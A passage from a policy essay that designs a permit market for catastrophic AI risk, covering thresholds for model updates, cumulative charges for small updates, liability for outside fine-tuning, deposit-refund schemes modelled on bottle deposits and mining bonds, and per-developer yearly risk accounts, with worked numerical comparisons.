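| Less than 10^-6 | Less than 1 | Accepts it, normally without a full calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1 to 10 | Accepts it if the plant's total is below 10^-4, or 100 units |
| More than 10^-5 | More than 10 | Normally refuses |

Core damage is much less serious than the catastrophes a permit market would cover, because the containment building usually keeps the radioactive material in. The guide sets limits ten times lower for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early. Under the guide, operators should also track the cumulative effect of their changes.

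An AI regulator could copy the question about new types of accident. A developer that connected a model to the internet for the first time, or let it edit its own training code, would need a full assessment however small it expected the added risk to be. The numerical limits would be harder to copy. The NRC's figures rest on long records of how often valves stick and generators fail to start, and even so the guide warns against treating the boundaries as exact. AI assessors have no comparable records. A test with 300 staged attacks can leave the number of permits owed anywhere from 2 to 29, so they could not use such a test to detect a change of half a permit.

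For this reason, the regulator should decide which updates to assess using criteria anyone can check. CERRE suggests lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those in the EU's guidance on software for medical devices. For AI, the list of substantial changes might include new tools, access to new systems, a removed or weakened safeguard, fine-tuning on data from outside the company, and a large increase in computing power per answer. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would go on the other list. The threshold in permits would then apply only to the assessment results.

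The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to handle updates that a developer can foresee. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but programs that learn from new data change too often for that. In 2022, Congress authorized "predetermined change control plans", which the FDA reviews together with the device. In its plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results the device must achieve and how it will handle the risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, but anything outside the plan follows the ordinary rules. The AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release.

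In a permit market, such a plan could cover a range of risk. Suppose the agent has a risk of 1,000 in a million before monitoring, and its monitor misses 1% of staged attacks. The developer proposes to update the agent every week, as long as the monitor misses no more than 1.2% and the agent scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities. It surrenders 12 permits for the year instead of 10, and the extra two cover any weekly update within those limits. An update that raised the miss rate to 1.5% would need a new assessment first. Testers would need well over 10,000 staged attacks to tell 1% from 1.2%, so this works only if software can run the attacks.

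CERRE observes that under the AI Act, companies can choose strategically how broadly to describe their planned changes, because a broad description spares them later reassessments. Permits would make broad descriptions more expensive. A developer that wanted room for the miss rate to reach 3% would have to surrender 30 permits at the start, though it might need only 10 of them.

### Thirty updates that cost nothing

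Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Suppose the regulator ignores updates that add less than 0.5 permits a year, and a developer makes 30 updates, spread evenly over a year, that each add 0.4. The developer surrenders no permits for them, but by the end of the year the model's yearly risk has risen by 12 in a million. This could happen without any plan to avoid the charge, if engineers released small improvements every week or two.

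The amount of risk not covered by permits depends on when assessors next estimate the risk of the whole model. If they do this each January, the developer pays for the extra 12 permits from then on, but 6 permits' worth of risk goes uncovered in the first year because the average update is in place for half of it. With quarterly estimates, only about 1.5 permits' worth would go uncovered over that year. If the developer paid only once, at release, all 12 would go uncovered every year until it retired the model.

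The remedy is to keep a running total of the increases for which the developer has not yet surrendered permits, and to charge when the total reaches the threshold:

1. The first update adds 0.4. The total is 0.4, and the developer owes nothing yet.
2. The second update brings the total to 0.8. Before releasing it, the developer surrenders 0.8 × the share of the year remaining, and the total returns to zero.
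3. The third update starts a new total at 0.4, and so on.

The developer now surrenders permits 15 times. The only uncovered risk is from each odd-numbered update during the twelve days before the next one, about 0.2 permits over the year instead of 6. The regulator could cover that too by requiring every developer to surrender half a permit in January to cover any total below the threshold.

Reductions in risk must also count towards the total. Otherwise, a developer that loosened a filter, adding 0.4 permits' worth of risk, and then tightened it again would pay for 6 permits after doing this 15 times, although the risk ended where it started.

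Errors in the entries carry over into the running total. If assessors consistently underestimate small updates by half, the total after 30 updates will be 6 when it should be 12. Updates can also interact, so that together they add more risk than the sum of their entries. Suppose a developer gives an agent a long-term memory and later lets it send email to strangers, and each change adds 0.4 on its own. An agent with both can plan over several weeks and recruit outside help, so the two together might add 3, but the running total would be 0.8.

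Assessors therefore need to test the current model from scratch periodically and replace the total with the result. A permit market could use the six-month schedule that the Code of Practice already has for the most capable models. CERRE proposes a similar periodic check for high-risk systems, to see whether many small updates amount to a substantial one, although it warns about the cost of complying. Its paper received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft and argues that routine updates should generally stay exempt, so its acceptance of a cumulative check counts in the check's favor.

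The threshold should depend on the cost of an assessment. If an assessment costs $200,000 and permits cost $1 million each, assessing an update that requires 0.1 permits costs twice as much as the permits are worth. The regulator can set a fairly high threshold if it keeps a running total of the risk added by updates below it, because the total limits how much risk can build up through them. Otherwise, each increase in the threshold lets developers add more risk through small updates without buying permits.

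### Fine-tuning by outsiders

Many of the people who change a model don't work for its developer. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note on the AI Act, finds that when an outsider fine-tunes a model, it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both should carry the duties. Responsibility for permits should depend mainly on who controls the parameters, which the Commission also considers an important factor.

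Some developers let customers upload examples to fine-tune a private version of a model, while keeping the parameters on their own machines. The developer should owe the permits for these versions, because it can screen the examples, test the result and refuse to run it. If 2,000 customers do this and assessors expect each version to add an average of 0.005 in a million to the yearly risk of catastrophe, the developer owes 10 permits. Nearly all of the added risk would come from the few versions in which a customer had trained the safeguards away, deliberately or not. A developer that tested every version and blocked those few might owe only one permit, and the money saved on the other nine would pay for a lot of testing.

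Sometimes a developer gives a company its own copy of the parameters under a private license, for example so that a bank can run the model in its own data center. The developer can no longer see each change, but it chose the customer and wrote the contract. It could owe the permits by default, but be allowed to register a transfer of the obligation to a licensee that can pay. New Zealand similarly lets airlines take over the carbon obligation from their fuel suppliers. After a transfer, the licensee would keep its own running total, starting from the risk estimate that came with its copy.

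For open weights, the publisher's permits already cover the risk from people who strip out the safeguards, so charging those people too would count the same risk twice. It would also be futile, because someone who removes safeguards to attack a power grid will not apply for a permit first.

The modifier should owe permits, however, when it adds more than a third of the original computing power. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by somebody else will change the systemic risk. The publisher's permits would not cover that change either. At $2 per chip-hour, a third of 10^26 operations costs about $37 million, while fine-tuning on the 6,000 examples of flawed code costs about $10. A company that can spend $37 million on computing can probably pay for permits, and a regulator can find it. The one-third rule is therefore a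 fair way to decide whether the publisher or the modifier should pay, though it is a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous.

Several companies could still modify a model in turn while each stays under the one-third line. If three companies each add 30% to the computing power of the last published version and publish the result, the final model has had 2.2 times the original computing power. The regulator can close this gap by measuring each modification against the last version for which somebody surrendered permits. The second company would then be over the line, at 69%, and would owe permits for everything added since the original. It would have to check a model's history before building on it.

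## Combining the charges and comparing the designs on one example

A charge on a single event either leaves part of a model's risk uncovered or gives the developer no reason to reduce the risk later. Charging for every event can make a developer surrender permits twice for the same risk. If it surrenders 70 permits before training, to cover everything the model may do, and another 40 when it releases the model, it has covered the release twice. A regulator can prevent this by treating the first permits as a deposit and returning some of them, or by keeping one account for each developer and requiring permits only for risk that the account doesn't cover yet.

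Suppose training and testing a model adds a 5 in a million chance of catastrophe, and using it inside the company adds 20 over the year. Public release adds 40 if the developer runs good safeguards and 100 if it runs none. At the end of June, the developer gives the model new tools that raise the yearly risk by 10, which adds 5 over the remaining half of the year. With safeguards, the model needs 5 + 20 + 40 + 5 = 70 permits for the year.

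### Depositing permits and earning them back

The simplest deposit is the one on a drink bottle. The buyer pays a fee with the drink and gets it back on returning the bottle (OECD, *Deposit refund schemes*). Someone who drops a bottle with a ten-cent deposit as litter loses ten cents, just as if the government had fined them, but nobody has to catch them. Bornstein and Bedi cite a return rate of 95% in Michigan after the first year of its program. Abreha and Robertson (2025) write in *Importing Trash?* that an extensive research literature finds such schemes significantly increase recycling.

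Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, showed that the same idea can work for any kind of pollution, including gases that nobody can meter. In one version of their model, a factory makes its product from a clean input and a dirty one, and each unit of the dirty input does D dollars of harm. The government could tax the dirty input at D, but only if it could measure it. It can instead tax the product and subsidize the clean input. If one more unit of the clean input yields a extra units of product, and one more unit of the dirty input yields b, the right rates are

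tax on each unit of product = D ÷ b

subsidy for each unit of clean input = D × a ÷ b

Suppose D is $8, b is 4 and a is 2. The tax is then $2 per product and the subsidy is $4 per clean unit. One more dirty unit makes four more products, so the factory pays $8 more in tax, which equals the harm. One more clean unit makes two more products, so the factory pays $4 more in tax and receives $4 in subsidy. The factory has the same incentives as under a tax on pollution, although the government looks only at sales and invoices. The subsidy wouldn't work alone, because it would make the product cheaper and people would buy more of it.

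The first half of the scheme is what Fullerton and Wolverton (1997), in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, call a "presumptive tax". The government taxes everyone as if they used the dirty method and refunds those who show that they didn't. Mansur cites their approach as a way to keep monitoring cheap while keeping the incentive to clean up further downstream.

An AI regulator would presume that the developer will release its model without safeguards, so the developer would deposit 125 permits before training: 5 for training and testing, 20 for internal use and 100 for the release. Once tests showed that its safeguards worked, it would get 60 back. In June it would surrender 5 more for the new tools, for a total of 70. Without safeguards it would get nothing back and would have surrendered 130 by the end of the year. Unlike a charge on training alone, the deposit rewards safeguards that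 the developer invents after the training run.

A refund resembles an offset, because both measure a cut in risk against a guess about what would have happened otherwise. With a deposit, though, the developer has already deposited permits to cover that guess. If assessors wrongly put the risk of release without safeguards at 150 instead of 100, the developer deposits 50 more permits, and later gets 50 more back if the refund is everything above the tested risk of 40. A fixed refund of 60% would return only 90 of the 150, so the developer would give up 60 permits instead of 40.

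Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, proposed a similar deposit for environmental damage that scientists can't yet predict. A firm would post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. It would get portions back, with interest, as it showed that the damage would be smaller. They expected the bond to cost firms little because the money would earn interest. Permits earn no interest, so a developer that could earn 10% a year elsewhere would lose about $4.5 million by leaving 60 permits, worth $60 million, with the regulator for nine months.

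The deposit could hurt other developers more. If the cap is 500 and four developers each deposit 125 permits, none are left for a fifth, although the four will need only 65 each, or 260 in all, if their safeguards work. The regulator could let each of them surrender 65 permits and post cash for the other 60, and keep 120 permits in reserve in case safeguards failed. That would leave 120 permits for other developers, and the cap would hold if no more than two of the four failed. But a trick that defeats one developer's filters often works on another's, so all four could fail together. Returning permits quickly is safer. Developers should also be able to save refunded permits for the next year, because otherwise a refund in late December would be almost worthless.

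### Checking a claim for a refund

A regulator can't see that a safeguard works the way a shop can see that a customer has returned a bottle. The closest precedent is the bond that the operator of an American surface coal mine posts before it digs and earns back by restoring the land. Under federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the operator gets 60% back after it has refilled and regraded the pit and controlled the drainage. It gets more once plants are growing again, although the regulator keeps enough to pay someone else to replant. The operator gets the rest only after it has been responsible for the land for a further period.

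To claim a refund, the operator files a notarized statement that it has done the work, advertises the claim in a local newspaper and writes to neighboring landowners and local authorities. The regulator inspects the site within 30 days, weather permitting. Anyone whose legal interests the refund might harm can object and ask for a public hearing. If there is no hearing, the regulator decides within 60 days of the claim.

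An AI regulator could copy most of this procedure. The developer would sign a statement listing its safeguards and where each one runs. Assessors chosen by the regulator would then try to defeat them. Outside researchers who had found a way past the filters could file an objection. If the tests went well, the regulator would return 36 of the 60 permits. It would keep the other 24 until the end of the year, when assessors would check the logs to see whether the developer had left its safeguards on.

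*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on the government having all the expertise. But a developer that could choose its auditor would choose a generous one, since each extra permit refunded is worth $1 million. The regulator should therefore assign the auditors and bill the developers. Even then, auditors could check a claim only if the company gave them enough access.

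Costanza and Cornwell would set up a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds, and the firm would have to prove its case. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to pay for better tests. Suppose testers stage 200 attacks on a service that would carry a risk of 100 in a million without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 120 of them. The best estimate is that the safeguards remove 60% of the risk, but with so few attacks the true share could plausibly be from 53% to 67%. If the regulator refunded permits only for the low end of that range, it would return 53. If the developer paid for 2,000 attacks and the safeguards again stopped 60%, the low end would rise to 58%, and the developer would get back five more permits, worth $5 million.

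Testers can attack a filter or an access limit thousands of times, but a claim that a model has no wish to harm anyone is much harder to test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have so far built safety cases. Until that work improves, the regulator should give most refunds for safeguards that outsiders can test by attacking them. Some real reductions in risk would then earn no refund. Fullerton and Wolverton warn of the same problem in pollution, where officials may find it hard to identify every clean input.

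Bornstein and Bedi suggest a simpler test, in which a developer gets its deposit back with interest if its model has caused no safety issues after a set period. This might work for frequent harms, but for catastrophes it would refund nearly everyone. A model with a 130 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year avoids one 99.987% of the time, and a model at 70 in a million avoids one 99.993% of the time. The chance of a refund is nearly the same for both, so a developer would have almost no reason to build the safeguards.

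The mining rules also let some financially strong companies promise to restore the land instead of posting a bond. These promises may not exceed 25% of the company's tangible net worth in the United States. Several of the largest American coal companies that had made these promises filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. If a mining company defaults on its bond, the regulator can spend the money on restoring the land, but no amount of money repairs a catastrophe that kills millions. An AI regulator should therefore accept permits or cash, but not promises.

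### One account for each developer

The second way to combine the charges is to record all of a developer's models in one account. Before any activity begins or expands, the developer surrenders permits for the risk it adds that year. Because each entry covers only the addition, the developer never pays twice for the same risk. The account for the example would look like this:

| Before the developer... | Permits surrendered | Total for the year |
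|---|---|---|
| Trains the model with tools and tests it | 5 | 5 |
| Lets its staff use the model | 20 | 25 |
| Releases the model with safeguards | 40 | 65 |
| Adds new tools in June | 5 | 70 |

The developer can also free up permits by cutting risk elsewhere in the company. If it retires an older model at the end of June that adds a risk of 20 in a million a year, it frees 10 permits for the second half of the year, twice what the new tools need. If each model were charged separately, the developer would have to sell the 10 permits and buy 5, which gives the same result with more paperwork.

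Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, rather than particular models or uses. A yearly account applies that principle to permits. It removes much of the reason to argue over whether a change is an update or a new model, since the developer owes the same number of permits either way. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which proposes rules for research papers, describes training a small but dangerous model as the main way to avoid a computing threshold. A developer with an account would owe permits for that model too. A new company that had trained nothing else might have no account, so the regulator would also need to require one from any developer whose model did well on tests of dangerous abilities.

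Risk sometimes moves from one developer's account to another company's. In New Zealand's carbon market, when a large fuel user takes over its supplier's obligation, the government removes that fuel from the supplier's obligation (Leining 2026, *A guide to the New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme*). Nine buyers of liquid fuel, three of coal and two of natural gas had taken over their suppliers' obligations by December 2025. Likewise, if a bank took over the permits for its private copy of a model, the regulator would subtract the risk from the developer's account on the same day it added the risk to the bank's. It should never subtract first, because the risk would then be in nobody's account until it was added to the bank's.

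Companies in New Zealand assess their own emissions and report them once a year, and the government may audit the reports. An AI account needs checks before each entry, because a correction the following March would come too late. The regulator could still settle small differences at the end of the year. It could also combine the account with a deposit by recording the deposited permits in the account and returning any that the developer did not need.

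### What each rule would charge

The differences between the rules are clearest when the developer changes its plans. In case A, it follows the plan above. In case B, it keeps the model private and uses it heavily inside the company, so internal use adds 60 in a million instead of 20. With 5 for training and testing, the total is 65. In case C, it releases the model without safeguards, and the total is 5 + 20 + 100 + 5 = 130.

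The training rule charges for a forecast of 70, which the assessors make before the run, without knowing which case will follow. The release rule charges only for public use, and the rule for release and updates also charges for changes to a public model. The last two columns show how many permits the developer saves by adding safeguards, which turns case C into case A, and by withholding the model, which turns case A into case B.

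| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | Saved by adding safeguards | Saved by withholding the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Release only | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Release and updates | 45 | 0 | 105 | 60 | 45 |
| Yearly account | 70 | 65 | 130 | 60 | 5 |
| Actual risk, in chances per million | 70 | 65 | 130 | 60 | 5 |

The training rule charges the right number of permits in case A because the forecast happened to be correct. In case C it charges nothing extra, so the developer saves the cost of the safeguards by dropping them. Seven developers with 70 permits each would fit under a cap of 500. If all seven dropped their safeguards, the risk would be 910 in a million, but the regulator would still have collected only 490 permits. In case B the rule overcharges by only 5 permits. The larger problem is that the developer has already surrendered its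 permits, so it could double its internal use again without owing more.

The release rule rewards safeguards correctly, because adding them saves 60 permits and reduces the risk by 60 in a million. But withholding the model saves 40 permits while reducing the risk by only 5 in a million. That could lead the developer to keep the model internal, which would leave 65 in a million of risk outside the cap.

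Adding a charge for updates covers 5 more permits' worth of risk in cases A and C. It also raises the number of permits a developer saves by withholding the model from 40 to 45, since a developer that never releases the model avoids the update charge too. If a regulator strengthened its rules for public models one at a time without covering internal use, each change would make secrecy more attractive.

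The deposit gives the same totals as the yearly account if the regulator collects more permits for extra internal use. In case B, the developer would deposit 125 permits, get 100 back when it gave up the release, and surrender 40 more before it expanded internal use, for a total of 65. If the regulator returned the 100 permits but did not check internal use, the developer would surrender only 25 in total.

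The yearly account matches the risk exactly only because the example assumes that everyone knows the figures. If assessors find only half of the risk from internal use, the account charges 60 permits in case A, 35 in case B and 120 in case C. Withholding the model then saves 25 permits instead of 5, so the account partly has the same flaw as the release rule.

The three errors in that account add up to 50 permits, compared with 65 under the training rule (0, 5 and 60). If assessors found only a fifth of the internal risk, its errors would add up to 80, and the training rule would be more accurate. That comparison favors the training rule because it assumes a perfect forecast for case A. Still, an account designed to cover everything can be less accurate than a crude charge if the assessors can't see inside the company.

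### Choosing a design and noticing a mistake

The best design depends on the developer, so a regulator may need more than one. The regulator should first ask whether the developer will publish the model's weights, because it can't correct a mistake once the weights are public.

If the weights will be published, the developer should surrender permits for all the expected future risk before publication, less any it has already deposited for the same risk. The regulator should then test the published model again each year, using the best tools that outsiders have built for it. If the assessors assumed that a first-year risk of 100 in a million would halve every year, the second test should give about 50. If it gives 90 and the risk keeps falling by a tenth each year, the total comes to 1,000 permits instead of the 200 the assessors expected. The regulator could protect itself by keeping part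 of the deposit for several years, as the mining rules do, and should assume the slower decline for the next model.

If a regulator can verify only computing power, for example because a developer is abroad or refuses to admit assessors, it should charge before training, at the high end of the assessors' range, and give no refunds for safeguards it can't test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends notice of planned training runs, from which the regulator would know when to collect. If outsiders can test the public service's safeguards by attacking them, the regulator can add refunds for those.

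If a small model matches much larger ones on tests of dangerous abilities, that is a sign that a charge on computing power has failed. The regulator should then charge for any model that passes a certain score on those tests, whatever computing power the developer reports. A second sign is that developers spend less on safeguards because the charge does not reward that spending. The regulator could make up for some of this by funding research on safeguards. Trout would spend the fees from his program this way, using a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. Under the usual version of the formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million from the government, while a project that received $4 million from a single backer would get nothing extra.

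When most of the risk is inside the company and assessors can examine it, the yearly account is the best choice, with a separate entry for internal use. The clearest sign of failure would be a serious incident caused by an activity that had no entry in the account. Another would be a developer lowering its estimates of internal risk whenever permits became more expensive, while its use of chips stayed the same. In either case, the regulator should require the developer to deposit permits for the most internal use its chips allow, and return only those for use that assessors can rule out. If repeated tests and incident reports instead showed that nearly all the danger came from the public, the regulator could replace detailed monitoring of internal use with a small fixed charge and spend the money on testing public safeguards.

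If a developer updates its models constantly, the regulator should keep a running total of the small changes in the account and test the whole model regularly. If the total is sometimes above the test result and sometimes below it, the differences are probably ordinary errors in the estimates. If the tests show more risk than the total quarter after quarter, the running total is unreliable. The regulator should then test more often and, until the gap closes, charge for each new update at the rate the full tests imply. For example, if the tests show twice as much risk as the total, the charge for each update should be twice its estimate.
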